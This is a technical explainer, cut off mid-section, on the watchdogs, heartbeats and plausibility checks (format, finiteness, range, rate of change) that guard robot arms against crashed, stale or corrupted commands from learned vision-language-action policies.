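# Watchdogs and plausibility checks on the commands that learned policies send to robots

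## What lies between a learned policy and a robot's motors?

A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's joint readings and often a written instruction into target positions or speeds for the robot. These targets, which one part of the control system passes to the next, are called setpoints. The network usually runs on an ordinary computer with a graphics processor, called the policy computer. That computer has no safety rating, although the robot it commands can break a person's wrist.

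Engineers put two sorts of check between a learned policy and a robot's motors. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reaction, such as a stop, unless the monitored computer resets it correctly and in time. A plausibility check tests whether a value could be correct, given fixed limits, earlier values or other signals. These checks work best against a computer that crashes or a cable that comes loose. A learned policy can also send the arm to the wrong place while the computer runs normally and the commands look plausible.

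A robot arm at a workbench might take metal brackets from a tray and hand them to a worker. Each command passes through several pieces of software between the camera above the bench and the arm's motors, and most of them change the command.

### From camera image to motor current

The learned policy could be a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a vision-language model and steered by written instructions. In the usual design, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns the image into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction and (in many systems) the joint readings, and an action decoder turns the result into robot commands. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) reports that these commands are nearly always positions, either joint angles or a gripper pose.

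Zhang and Deng put one pass through a VLA at 50 to 300 milliseconds, or roughly 3 to 20 inferences a second. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a paper on steering a medical endoscope, timed three models at about 1.5, 5 and 14 inferences a second. Robots need setpoints far more often than that. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) gives 500 a second or more for industrial robot controllers, and Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* specifies 1,000 a second for the company's research arms.

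The policy closes part of the gap by producing an action chunk, a short sequence of future setpoints, in one inference. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a policy predicts ten actions, and the robot executes five before switching to a newer chunk. However, every action in a chunk is based on the same image. The fastest model in *EndoVLA-OOV* produces 20 actions per inference, so in theory it could supply about 285 actions a second, but it would still process only 14 images a second. Typical chunks last half a second to two seconds, according to Zhang and Deng. If the worker pulls a hand back in that time, the remaining actions in the chunk don't reflect it.

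An experiment in *vla.cpp* (2026) shows how old the image behind an action can get. A UR10e arm executed a chunk of 25 actions at 20 a second, then waited for the next chunk. The round trip from request to reply took between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds, depending on which of four backends ran the model. The last action started 1.2 seconds into the chunk, so the image behind it was about 1.3 seconds old with the fastest backend and 4.9 seconds old with the slowest.

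The interpolator closes the rest of the gap. This software fills in between the policy's slow setpoints to produce the fast, smooth stream the robot needs. To turn 20 actions a second into 1,000 setpoints a second, it has to produce 50 setpoints for every action. Because the stream's regular rhythm comes from the interpolator, it is poor evidence about the state of the policy.

Next comes the robot controller, the manufacturer's motion controller, which turns setpoints into motor commands. Zhang and Deng describe it as a set of nested feedback loops, each faster than the one outside it. The outer loop runs up to 1,000 times a second and works out a torque for each joint, in its simplest form:

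torque = Kp × (target position − measured position) + Kd × (target speed − measured speed)

Kp and Kd are fixed gains that set how stiffly the joint holds its target. An inner loop converts the torque into a motor current, and the drive regulates that current at a still higher rate. The formula is the same for an intended contact and an obstacle. If a setpoint lies on the far side of the worker's forearm, the position error persists, the torque grows with it, and the arm pushes until something gives way or a limit trips.

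### Safety functions, ratings and safe states

The safety controller sits beside this chain. It is safety-rated, separate from the policy computer, and can force the robot to stop. It may be a separate box or built into the robot. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13849-1, 2023), the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, allows both.

A safety controller carries out safety functions. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to the standard from Germany's statutory accident insurers, defines a safety function as one that reduces the risk from a particular hazard to an acceptable level. The function runs from a sensor through logic to an actuator. A typical one stops the arm when a person steps into its danger zone. The current edition of the standard requires the designer to write down the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the safe state the reaction should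 reach, and the reliability required, according to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).

A safe state is a condition in which the hazard can no longer do harm. For an arm this usually means standstill, and there is more than one way to get there. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* lists the usual stop categories:

- category 0 cuts motor power at once and applies the brakes;
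- category 1 brings the arm to rest under control, then applies the brakes and cuts the power;
- category 2 also brings the arm to rest under control, but then monitors the standstill instead of cutting the power.

Stopping a robot can sometimes be dangerous. According to the same manual, a gripper may drop its object when the power supply fails, and the arm sinks a few centimetres as its locking bolts engage. Either could injure a worker whose hand is under the bracket.

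A safety rating expresses how reliably a safety function works when needed. ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels (PL), from a to e. The related standard IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), of which machinery needs only the first three. The two scales line up by the probability that the function fails dangerously in any hour of operation:

| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Safety integrity level |
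|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

The number alone does not settle the level. Franka gives nearly all of its arm's safety functions a figure of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, about one dangerous failure in 21 million hours, and rates them PL d. The function that cuts power to the gripper has almost the same figure, 6.2 × 10⁻⁸, yet reaches only PL b. The difference lies in the structure. Most of the functions have a Category 3 design, in which a single fault does not disable the function, while the gripper cut-off is Category B, which requires neither that tolerance nor any fault detection. (Designers also count how many of its own dangerous failures a function detects, a quantity with its own rules and its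 own disputes.)

The level a safety function needs depends on the hazard. The designer judges whether the injury would heal, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could still get out of the way. DGUV's guide gives more than once every fifteen minutes as an example of frequent exposure, and a worker who takes a bracket every minute is exposed far more often than that. The payload also matters. Part 2 of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. Earlier editions required PL d and Category 3 for all safety functions. The 2025 edition has largely dropped that rule and assigns a default level to each function, according to a technical article by IBF Solutions.

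So a rating applies to a function, not to the whole robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), part 1 of the same standard, avoids the term "collaborative robot" for a similar reason, which is that only an application can be validated as collaborative. A rating also doesn't cover the quality of the commands. A speed limit at PL d will very probably act when the arm moves too fast, but it doesn't check whether the arm is moving to the right place.

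### Five kinds of bad output

What reaches the robot from a policy computer can be bad in five ways. Back at the bench, with the arm halfway between the tray and the worker:

- Absent or late. The policy program crashes, or the next chunk takes three seconds instead of a tenth of one. No new setpoint arrives and the arm stalls with the bracket in mid-air. Milder cases are routine: *FutureRTC* (2026) describes the stop-and-go motion of robots that wait for each inference to finish.
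- Frozen or stale. Setpoints arrive on time, but they repeat one old value, or the policy computed them from an old image. The arm reaches for the place where the worker's hand was a second ago. This needs no broken part. *FutureRTC* shows that it also happens when a robot keeps moving during inference and then executes a chunk based on the scene as it was before.
- Invalid in form. The message holds six joint angles for an arm with seven joints, or one of them is "not a number", the marker a computer stores after an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. The robot controller can do nothing sensible with it.
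- Erratic. One chunk takes the bracket to the left of the worker's arm, the next to the right, the one after that to the left again. Either route would do. The alternation could end in a collision with the very arm that both routes avoid.
- Confidently wrong. Every setpoint is timely, valid, smooth and consistent with the last, and together they carry the bracket to the worker's face instead of the open palm.

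The distinction between erratic and confidently wrong behaviour comes from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, in which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used it to build a monitor for learned policies. "Confident" here means that the policy behaves steadily, not that the network reported a high probability of being right, since often there is no such number to report. Agia and colleagues worked with diffusion policies, which produce a chunk by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Computing how probable such a policy considers a given action is hard, so they drew many sample chunks and compared them with the samples from the previous inference. In the example of ten predicted actions and five executed, two successive chunks overlap for five moments, and the comparison covers those moments. If the plans for the overlap agree time after time, the policy counts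 as consistent, though it may be consistently wrong.

The kinds describe what arrives at a given point in the chain, so one fault can change kind along the way. When the policy crashes but the interpolator keeps repeating its last target, absent output upstream becomes frozen output downstream. A camera that keeps delivering the same picture may lead to a smooth chunk, which the robot controller cannot distinguish from a confidently wrong one. Agia and colleagues count near-constant output among the failures of a consistent policy, but it still merits its own category at the controller, because software can detect an unchanging number without any information about the task.

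### Three places for a check

A check can run on the policy computer, in the robot controller or in the safety controller. Each has less information about the task than the one before it, and if any of them has a safety rating, it is only the safety controller.

A check on the policy computer can use the images, the instruction, whole action chunks and, if needed, several sampled chunks. This is the only place where software can compare a plan with the scene. However, the check shares a processor and an operating system with the program it checks, so a crash may stop both. Such checks often have names that suggest protection. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide from a software project for robot policies, describes a "safety layer" that rejects invalid numbers, clamps joint targets and step sizes, and holds the last safe target or enters a safe state when no fresh action arrives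 in time. The design is sensible, but the layer is C++ code on the robot's computer, and the guide gives no safety rating for it. The guide also says that the project's own deployment helper does not implement a production safety loop for the motor driver.

The robot controller receives setpoints and measures the joints, but it has no information about the workbench. Franka Robotics' controller drops any command that misses the one-millisecond cycle, extrapolates the motion across the gap, and stops the arm after 20 lost packets in a row, or 20 milliseconds. It also stops the arm if successive commanded values differ too much. Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for users of the arm, attributes the lost-packet stop to "safety considerations". The stop may well prevent injuries, but Franka's hardware manual does not list it among the arm's rated safety functions, and the manual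 tells integrators not to rely on unrated functions being available. A risk assessment for the workbench therefore cannot count this stop as a safeguard.

The safety controller is the only one of the three that is safety-rated, but it has the least information about the task. On the Franka arm, the rated functions monitor the actual speed and position of the flange, elbow, wrist and tool, whatever the policy commanded, along with inputs such as the emergency stop. The controller can stop the arm if the bracket leaves the permitted box or exceeds the speed limit, but a bracket moving slowly towards the worker's face inside the box violates neither limit.

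## How does a controller notice that the policy computer has stopped or slowed down?

A policy program that has crashed cannot report the crash, so another device has to detect it. A watchdog does this with a timer that restarts whenever the policy computer sends a recurring signal, called the heartbeat. If the timer runs out before the next heartbeat arrives, the watchdog registers the signal as missing. How much protection this gives depends mostly on which event in the software sends the heartbeat and how long the timer runs.

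### Four kinds of watchdog

Suppose the policy at the bench runs in a loop. Every half second it reads a camera image, runs inference, sends the resulting chunk and resets the watchdog.

The simplest watchdog is a timeout, here of perhaps 600 milliseconds, which the program must reset before it expires. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, includes it in a catalogue of techniques, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009). A timeout catches a program that hangs, for instance while it waits for an unplugged camera. It misses a program that runs too fast, because it limits the time between resets but doesn't require them at a fixed period. If the inference call fails immediately and the program ignores the error, a loop that normally takes 500 milliseconds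 may take 5, so the timer restarts 200 times a second and never expires.

The timer also needs its own clock, because a timer that shares the processor's clock slows down when the processor does. Most microcontrollers have a built-in watchdog, but *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, a guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices, advises designers not to rely on it alone, because a defect in the chip may disable the watchdog too. A watchdog thread on the policy computer has the same weakness, because it freezes if the operating system does.

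A windowed watchdog also sets a minimum time between resets. With a window from 400 to 600 milliseconds, a loop that takes only 5 milliseconds trips the watchdog at the first early reset. The watchdog still misses a program that runs its steps in the wrong order but takes the usual time. For example, if a programming error makes the loop send its chunk of commands before it runs the new inference, every chunk goes out one cycle late, but the loop still takes half a second.

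Monitoring the order in which routines run catches that error. In the version that Analog Devices describes, each routine writes its own code word to a list as it runs, and after the last routine the program resets the watchdog only if the list is correct. If the program sends before it infers, two code words are in the wrong order and the program doesn't reset the watchdog. The check misses a routine that runs in order but produces nonsense, because that routine still writes its code word. A processor with faulty arithmetic could also pass, because comparing the list takes very little computation.

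A challenge-response watchdog requires the computer to calculate the answer to a challenge. Analog Devices' MAX42500 chip holds an eight-bit number. The computer reads it, shifts the bits one place to the left, fills the empty place on the right with a bit computed from the old ones, and writes the result back within the time window. The correct answers run through all 255 non-zero values in a scrambled order before repeating, so a computer stuck on one message fails the next challenge. However, the main processor normally calculates the answer, while a learned policy runs mostly on the graphics processor, so the computer can pass every challenge even when the graphics processor is returning wrong results.

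Watchdogs can fail too, and a failed one looks the same as a working one that has had no reason to act. The catalogue's remedy is to test the timer at start-up and let the system start only if the timer works. On a robot, an operator could withhold the heartbeat before each shift and confirm that the arm does not move.

When the watchdog timer expires, it has to act on the robot controller or the safety controller, because restarting the policy computer does not stop an arm that is still executing its last chunk of actions. The chips in Analog Devices' guide restart the processor they monitor, and the surrounding system then has to enter a safe state.

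### Where the heartbeat comes from

The catalogue requires designers to place the reset points correctly in the program but gives no rule for doing so, and the most convenient place is wrong for a learned policy.

Franka allows the user's program about 300 microseconds of computing time per command, which is far too little for an inference. A separate streaming process, which may include the interpolator, therefore takes each chunk from the policy and sends it to the robot controller at the rate the robot requires. The controller receives only this stream, which is not a reliable heartbeat for the policy.

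Say the policy delivers 50 setpoints at a time, one for every 20 milliseconds, so that each delivery covers one second. Normally it replans halfway through, and the new delivery replaces the second half of the old one. Now the policy dies just after a delivery:

- At 0 ms, the streaming process has 50 setpoints and starts sending them.
- At 500 ms, the next delivery is due. It doesn't arrive, and the process carries on with the old one.
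- At 980 ms, the process sends its last setpoint.
- At 1,080 ms, a 100 ms timeout on the stream runs out.

The timeout has nothing to detect for about a second. For the first half of that second, the arm moves as it would with a healthy policy. It then follows setpoints that the policy should have replaced, so it doesn't correct for any movement of the worker's hand. If the streaming process repeats its last target when it runs out of new ones, the stream never stops and the timeout never fires.

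Moving the heartbeat to the policy computer helps only if the right event triggers it. A background thread that sends "alive" ten times a second will keep sending while an inference hangs. A heartbeat sent at the start of each inference will keep coming even if every inference fails. Sending it at the end of each inference is better, but an inference can finish using an old image. If the camera driver crashes and leaves its last picture in the buffer, the policy will keep planning from that picture, and the heartbeats will still arrive on schedule.

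So the heartbeat should depend on a completed inference on a new observation. One way to do this is to number the camera frames and send the frame number along with each chunk. The watchdog restarts its timer only when a chunk arrives with a higher number than the last. (A camera can also number its frames correctly while the picture itself is frozen, which takes a different check.)

With a limit of 600 milliseconds, this watchdog fires then in the example instead of at 1,080 milliseconds. About 20 setpoints, or 400 milliseconds of planned movement, are still unused, and the streaming process can use them to slow the arm along its path instead of halting it abruptly. The limit can't go below 500 milliseconds because silence up to that length is normal, so faster detection requires a policy that replans more often.

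The same problem arises inside a single processor that runs tasks of different priority. A designer can have the lowest-priority task reset the watchdog. That task runs only when the others leave time for it, so during an overload it can't reset the watchdog and the timer runs out. If a timer interrupt resets the watchdog instead, the resets may continue through an overload. Neither method reliably detects that one particular task has stopped. A stopped task uses no processor time, which if anything leaves more for the lowest-priority task to keep resetting the watchdog.

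Lawsuits over Toyota's electronic throttle dealt partly with whether its watchdog could detect a dead task. US regulators had asked NASA whether the electronics could make a car accelerate by itself. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation Appendix C*, the lowest-priority task reset the watchdog in the 2005 Camry. The main report, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, says a search through more than 280,000 lines of code found no software path to such a failure, but it does describe a theoretical one, in which faulty software opens the throttle and keeps resetting the watchdog. Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, whose team had access to the code for about 18 months, reached a different view. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* places the reset in a timer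 interrupt and calls the design incapable of ever detecting the death of most tasks. Of the 24 tasks, Barr listed 15 whose death went undetected in at least one vehicle test, and only one whose death triggered the watchdog. On either account of the reset, a task could die while the watchdog kept getting its resets. The federal judge in one case, Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, let Barr testify about the watchdog but not about the cause of the crash, because the plaintiff's experts had not reliably identified the defect responsible. The design-defect claim went ahead, but the ruling did not decide whose account of the code was right. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced after NASA's investigation that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas", while Koopman (2014), another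 expert for the plaintiffs, stressed that NASA had found no "smoking gun" but had not exonerated the system.

### How long the timer should run

Inference times vary, and the rare slow ones determine how short a timeout can be. A policy that runs 2 inferences a second runs 7,200 an hour. If one result in 100,000 arrives after the timeout, the robot stops needlessly about every 14 hours:

time between false stops = 1 / (inferences per second × share of late results) = 1 / (2 × 0.00001) = 50,000 seconds

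At 10 inferences a second, if about one result in 100,000 is late, the controller makes a false stop every 2.8 hours. At 2 inferences a second, limiting false stops to one per month of continuous running requires that only about one result in 5 million be late.

Neither an average inference time nor a short test shows how often results will be late. Suppose a 14-hour test of 100,000 inferences finds no late results. At the usual 95% confidence, the true share of late results could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would cause a false stop every 4.6 hours. This calculation assumes that late results are independent, but they may well cluster, for example when the graphics processor overheats or another program uses part of it. The robot might then run for a week without trouble and stop five times in one afternoon.

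False stops are a reason to lengthen the timeout, and the distance the arm covers in the meantime is a reason to shorten it. In the worst case the fault occurs just after a heartbeat, and the arm keeps moving until the timer runs out:

distance before detection = speed × timeout

| Time to detection | Distance at 0.25 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.5 cm | 2 cm |
| 100 ms | 2.5 cm | 10 cm |
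| 600 ms | 15 cm | 60 cm |
| 1,080 ms | 27 cm | 108 cm |

The last two rows show the dead policy from the example, first with the heartbeat tied to new inferences and then with a timeout on the stream. After the controller detects the failure, the arm travels further before it stops. If the worker's hand might be 10 centimetres away, and the arm takes 4 centimetres to stop from 0.25 metres a second, then detection must happen within the remaining 6 centimetres, which the arm covers in 240 milliseconds.

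A policy that delivers every 500 milliseconds can't meet that limit, however reliable it is. The designer could slow the arm to about 0.1 metres a second, so that it takes 600 milliseconds to travel the same 6 centimetres, or make the policy replan about five times a second. Otherwise the protection has to come from something independent of the policy, such as a sensor that detects the hand.

A single timeout can also miss a gradual slowdown. If inference normally takes 100 milliseconds and creeps up to 300, a 600-millisecond timer never runs out, although every chunk is now based on an image 200 milliseconds older than before. Software can track the share of results that miss a tighter limit, say 150 milliseconds, and raise an alarm when that share grows, without stopping the arm for each late result. Franka's interface reports a similar figure for its network link, the success rate of control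 commands, which Franka advises users to monitor.

### What a robot does when packets go missing

The robot controller's timeout can be much shorter, because it monitors the command stream rather than the policy. Franka's research arms take their commands over UDP, a network protocol that does not resend lost packets. Each one-millisecond cycle has to cover the network round trip and the user's computation. In a sample test of 10,000 packets on Franka's troubleshooting page, the round trip took 0.24 milliseconds on average. The slowest took 0.50 milliseconds, which left half a millisecond for computation.

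At 1,000 commands a second, one late packet in 100,000 means one every 100 seconds, so a controller that stopped at the first loss would hardly be usable. Franka avoids this by triggering an error, "communication_constraints_violation", only after 20 losses in a row. Counting consecutive losses is a good way to tell random losses from an outage. Even if a very bad link lost one packet in ten at random, the chance of losing every packet in any given run of 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰, so 20 losses in a row almost certainly mean that something has broken or frozen.

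When packets stop arriving, the controller extrapolates by assuming constant acceleration for motion commands and constant torque for torque commands. If an arm is moving at 0.25 metres a second and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared when the packets stop, it will cover 5.4 millimetres in the next 20 milliseconds, slightly more than the 5 millimetres it would cover at constant speed. It will then be moving at 0.29 metres a second.

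Shorter gaps can stop the arm in another way. The controller works out each joint's speed from successive positions:

speed = (new position − previous position) / 0.001 s

After a gap, the previous position is an extrapolated one. If the user's program began to slow the joint during the gap, the next real setpoint lies slightly behind it. A mismatch of 0.0005 radians, about 0.03 degrees, then looks like a change in speed of 0.5 radians per second in one millisecond, or an acceleration of 500 radians per second squared. The arm can stop with a discontinuity error as a result. Franka warns that intermittent losses can cause such errors even when the original signal is within all limits, so an engineer who sees one should check the network as well as the policy.

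At the bench, a 20-millisecond timeout works very well against a pulled cable or a crashed streaming process, since the arm travels only about half a centimetre before the controller reacts. But the timeout can't detect that the policy has stopped until the current chunk of actions runs out, and it never will if the streaming process then keeps sending the last position. The streaming process could bring the arm to rest when the policy's heartbeat is overdue, then stop sending so that the robot's own timeout triggers. This relies on the streaming process, though, which usually has no safety rating either.

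These figures apply to one maker's arms. Anyone who connects a policy to a different robot needs the equivalent details from its manual: the cycle time, what the controller does during a gap, how many missed cycles lead to a stop, and what clears the error.

Franka's software includes a command, "automaticErrorRecovery", that clears an error and lets the program continue without anyone touching the robot. Franka tells programmers to check first that the error is not critical. A programmer tired of false stops might call the command in a loop, and a dead connection would then cause a series of short pauses instead of a stop that someone investigates. The controller raises an error if a new motion doesn't start from the last commanded position, but an old chunk of setpoints can pass that test if the program resumes it where the arm stopped, even though a nearby worker may have moved in the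 meantime. It is safer to discard the remaining setpoints, take a new image and wait for a completed inference before the arm moves again.

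## How can frozen, stale or invalid outputs be recognised?

A setpoint that arrives on time may still be unusable. The simplest case is NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation. Any sum or product that involves NaN is also NaN, so one undefined step inside a policy's network can turn every joint angle in a chunk into NaN.

### Why a range check can miss NaN

A range check ought to stop NaN, but whether it does depends on how the programmer writes it. Asking whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to some number always gives the answer "false". Take a joint that can turn from −2.9 to 2.9 radians. One programmer writes a test that rejects bad values, and another writes a test that accepts good ones:

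- reject if angle > 2.9 or angle < −2.9
- accept only if angle ≥ −2.9 and angle ≤ 2.9

The two tests agree for ordinary numbers but differ for NaN, which makes every comparison in both tests false. The first test rejects a value only when a comparison is true, so it lets NaN through. The second accepts a value only when its comparisons are true, so it rejects NaN.

Many controllers clamp a value instead of rejecting it, which means that they replace anything outside the range with the nearest limit. A common way to write this in the C language is:

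clamped = fmin(fmax(angle, −2.9), 2.9)

The function fmax returns the larger of two numbers and fmin the smaller, so together they can clamp a joint angle between −2.9 and 2.9, turning 3.4 into 2.9. However, both functions treat NaN as missing data. Oracle's manual page for fmax says, "If just one argument is a NaN, the other argument is returned." So fmax(NaN, −2.9) gives −2.9, fmin leaves that unchanged, and the robot receives a command to swing the joint to its lower limit. If the programmer nests the functions the other way round, the joint goes to its upper limit. Either result is an ordinary number within the permitted range, so it passes any later finiteness or range check. Other languages and processors have different rules. *minNum maxNum Removal Demotion v3*, a background paper on floating-point arithmetic, documents several minimum and maximum functions that treat NaN differently,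 so a clamp needs testing again when it moves to another platform.

On 29 October 2020, a driverless Roborace car drove into a wall, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 381*. One of the team's engineers, quoted in The Drive's *Why that autonomous race car crashed straight into a wall*, traced the crash to an earlier lap, when a human driver took the car to the start line. The steering signal apparently became NaN during that lap, and the steering locked at its maximum to the right. When the car got permission to race, it accelerated normally with the wheels still turned. The car's software may not have contained a clamp built from fmin and fmax, but such a clamp would produce the same symptom. The team had never seen the NaN in testing, according to Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020).

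### The order of the checks

Checks on the content of a message work best in a fixed order: format, finiteness, range, and change since the last value.

The format check tests whether the message has the expected fields, numeric type and number of values. It comes first because the later checks depend on each value being matched to the right joint. If a message for a seven-joint arm is missing its first value, the other six may all be valid angles but be assigned to the wrong joints.

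In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested a format check on a simulated arm. A language model wrote a pick-and-place plan as structured text, and Joy corrupted the text by deleting required fields or breaking the syntax. The check rejected the plan in all 15 runs, and the arm never moved. The task failed every time because the system had no way to request a new plan.

Joy also injected a fault that shifted the arm's targets to places it could not reach. All 30 runs with this fault failed, 15 with the language model and 15 with a scripted planner, and the block ended up 18 to 32 centimetres from its destination. Joy injected the fault after the format check, but the check would have missed it anyway because a shifted target is still three ordinary coordinates. Detecting this fault requires checking whether the arm can reach the target.

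The finiteness check rejects NaN and infinity. It has to come before the clamp, for the reason above, and also before any smoothing. UniLabSim's simulation prototype smooths the policy's output with an exponential moving average, whose usual formula is:

smoothed value = α × new value + (1 − α) × previous smoothed value

If one new value is NaN, the smoothed value becomes NaN. It then enters the next calculation as the previous value, so the output stays NaN until someone resets the filter. Setting α = 1 turns off smoothing for ordinary numbers but doesn't clear the fault, because this formula still multiplies the previous value by zero, and zero times NaN is NaN.

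A controller can also produce NaN from valid inputs, for instance when it divides by the length of a zero-length movement, so checking only the incoming command would miss this. PickNik's *ros2_control in MoveIt Pro*, the documentation for a commercial robot control package, describes checks for NaN and infinity at every boundary from version 9.4 onwards. These cover incoming commands, sensor and joint readings, the setpoints that the controller generates, and the final command to the hardware. When a controller finds NaN or infinity, it stops the robot, or refuses to start if the robot is idle, and logs the value. PickNik states that the software is not safety-rated. The checks also run inside the control loop, so they stop if the loop stops.

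The range check compares each value with the joint's limits. UniLabSim's guide recommends clamping values outside them, which is reasonable for a target of 2.93 radians when the limit is 2.90. But a target of 90 probably means that a program sent degrees instead of radians, and clamping it would move the joint to 2.90 radians, or 166 degrees, instead of the intended 90 degrees. Rejecting a value that far out of range and stopping is safer.

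The check on change catches values that lie inside the range but far from the previous one. If the same faulty program sends 2 degrees as the number 2, the robot reads it as 2 radians, or 115 degrees, which is within limits. But if the joint was at 0.03 radians a moment earlier, a jump of almost 2 radians in one step gives the error away. (How large a step to allow follows from the joint's limits on speed and acceleration.)

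This check should compare each value with the last accepted setpoint rather than the last received one. Otherwise it rejects the first wrong value, stores it for the next comparison, and accepts the second wrong value because it matches the first. At start-up, when there is no earlier setpoint, the check can use the measured joint position instead.

UniLabSim recommends testing these checks separately before connecting a motor, by injecting a NaN and confirming that the software rejects it, then sending a target outside the range and confirming that the software clamps it. As the race team discovered, NaN occurs too rarely for ordinary test runs to exercise the check. The NaN test is worth repeating after each rebuild, because some compilers offer an optimisation that assumes NaN never occurs and can remove the finiteness check from the finished program.

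### Hardware errors that look like ordinary numbers

A defective processor seldom produces NaN directly. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor while it ran 63 short test programs. About 28,000 runs ended in a hang or a reported error, and about 25,000 finished with wrong results and no warning. Those silent cases contained 600 million wrong values:

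| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.3% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.0% |

A finiteness check would have missed 99% of these values. A range check would also have missed most of the zeros, because zero is a valid angle for most joints.

The share may be higher at the output of a policy. Tung and colleagues counted wrong values after a short program, but a policy passes its numbers through many layers, where one very large value can overflow and turn the whole output into NaN. In *FATCAT* (2026), hardware faults in a policy on a real arm often produced NaN, which a check caught, but some produced wrong movements that looked ordinary. *BitIR* (2026) injected faults into programs on graphics processors from several manufacturers. The faults more often caused an explicit failure on NVIDIA hardware and a silently wrong result on AMD hardware.

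Running every inference twice and comparing the results would catch many of the remaining errors, but it would double the computation. The second run should use a different processor, since a permanent defect can produce the same wrong answer both times.

Range checks are more useful inside the network, where designers know how large each intermediate result should be. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that appear when a chip runs at reduced voltage to save battery power. Their main test case was an agent that plays Minecraft, using a language model to plan subtasks and a smaller network to pick each action. In simulation, they flipped random bits in the results of the networks' matrix multiplications.

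The networks calculated with integers, which have no NaN, so a finiteness check would not have detected any errors. Xie and colleagues designed a small circuit that compares each result with the largest value the network should produce and replaces anything larger with zero. When one bit in 100,000 was wrong in the planner, the circuit raised the success rate for making a wooden pickaxe from 0% to 85%.

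Replacing an invalid value with zero works well inside a network because the next layer combines each result with many others. But doing the same to the policy's final output would send a joint to angle zero.

The circuit did not catch errors within the normal range. At 0.75 volts instead of the usual 0.9, it restored on average 71% of the agent's error-free success rate. Xie and colleagues then transformed the planner's weights to spread unusually large values over many numbers, which allowed a tighter limit and raised the figure to 97%.

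The planner began to fail at about 2 wrong bits in 100 million, and the network that picked actions at about 1 in 10,000, roughly 5,000 times as many. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how often each network runs. A wrong plan misdirects hundreds of steps, but the next inference can correct a wrong action. A robot policy that replans often should likewise be able to correct errors that last only one inference, but a permanent defect would affect every inference.

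### A robot holding still or a stuck process

Suppose the arm has reached the worker and is holding out the bracket. A healthy policy sends the same joint angles again and again until the worker takes it. A streaming process that has lost its policy and keeps repeating the last target sends the same angles too. The numbers can't separate the two cases, so the receiver needs other evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What may still be wrong |
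|---|---|---|
| Message counter | The streaming process is producing new messages | The messages may contain old setpoints |
| Inference counter | The policy has finished another inference | The inference may have used an old image |
| Time of the observation | The recorded age of the image | The camera driver may put a new time on an old picture |
| Bit-identical values | The values may be old ones | A still scene can also produce them |
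| Known-answer test | The network still calculates correctly | The camera may be frozen, or a fault may begin after the test |

A message counter is easy to add and detects a network device that keeps delivering one old packet. An inference counter gives more information about the policy but, like the heartbeat, it must be triggered by completed inferences. If the streaming process increases the inference counter with every message sent, it duplicates the message counter.

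The observation time, like a frame number, must come from the image and be sent with the chunk, because a timestamp added at sending records only when the message left. The camera and the controller also need synchronised clocks. If the camera's clock is 200 milliseconds ahead of the controller's, a 300-millisecond-old image appears only 100 milliseconds old.

Repeated outputs are good evidence of stale data only for some policies. A diffusion policy uses random noise, so its outputs normally differ slightly even when the scene is motionless. If two of its action chunks match bit for bit, the software is almost certainly repeating old data, unless a programmer has made the noise the same each time.

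Other policies choose each value from a fixed set. If such a policy divides the joint's range of 5.8 radians into 256 steps, each step is 0.023 radians, or 1.3 degrees, and smaller corrections often leave the output unchanged. The policy could send exactly the same numbers for a minute while the arm holds out the bracket, and an alarm for repeated values would stop the arm for no reason. The comparison should also use the chunks as the policy outputs them, since an interpolator can hide a repetition or create one.

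A known-answer test feeds the policy a stored image, instruction and set of joint readings, and compares the output with a chunk recorded when the system was known to work. It can reveal damaged weights, the wrong model version, or a graphics processor that returns meaningless values on time. If the policy generates actions from random noise, the test must use the same starting noise each time. The comparison needs a small tolerance because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits. Several different test inputs are better than one because damage may shift the output for a single input by less than the tolerance.

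The test takes time away from controlling the robot, and it cannot detect a fault that starts between tests until the next one runs. With one test a minute and two inferences a second, the policy could send nearly 120 bad chunks before the next test exposes a permanent fault. A fault that corrupts a single inference will usually be gone by then. The software must also keep the test output from reaching the robot, or the arm will act on the stored scene.

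### Fresh commands from an old picture

A policy with a frozen camera can pass every output check described so far, because it still sends new, valid setpoints, even though it computes them from an old image.

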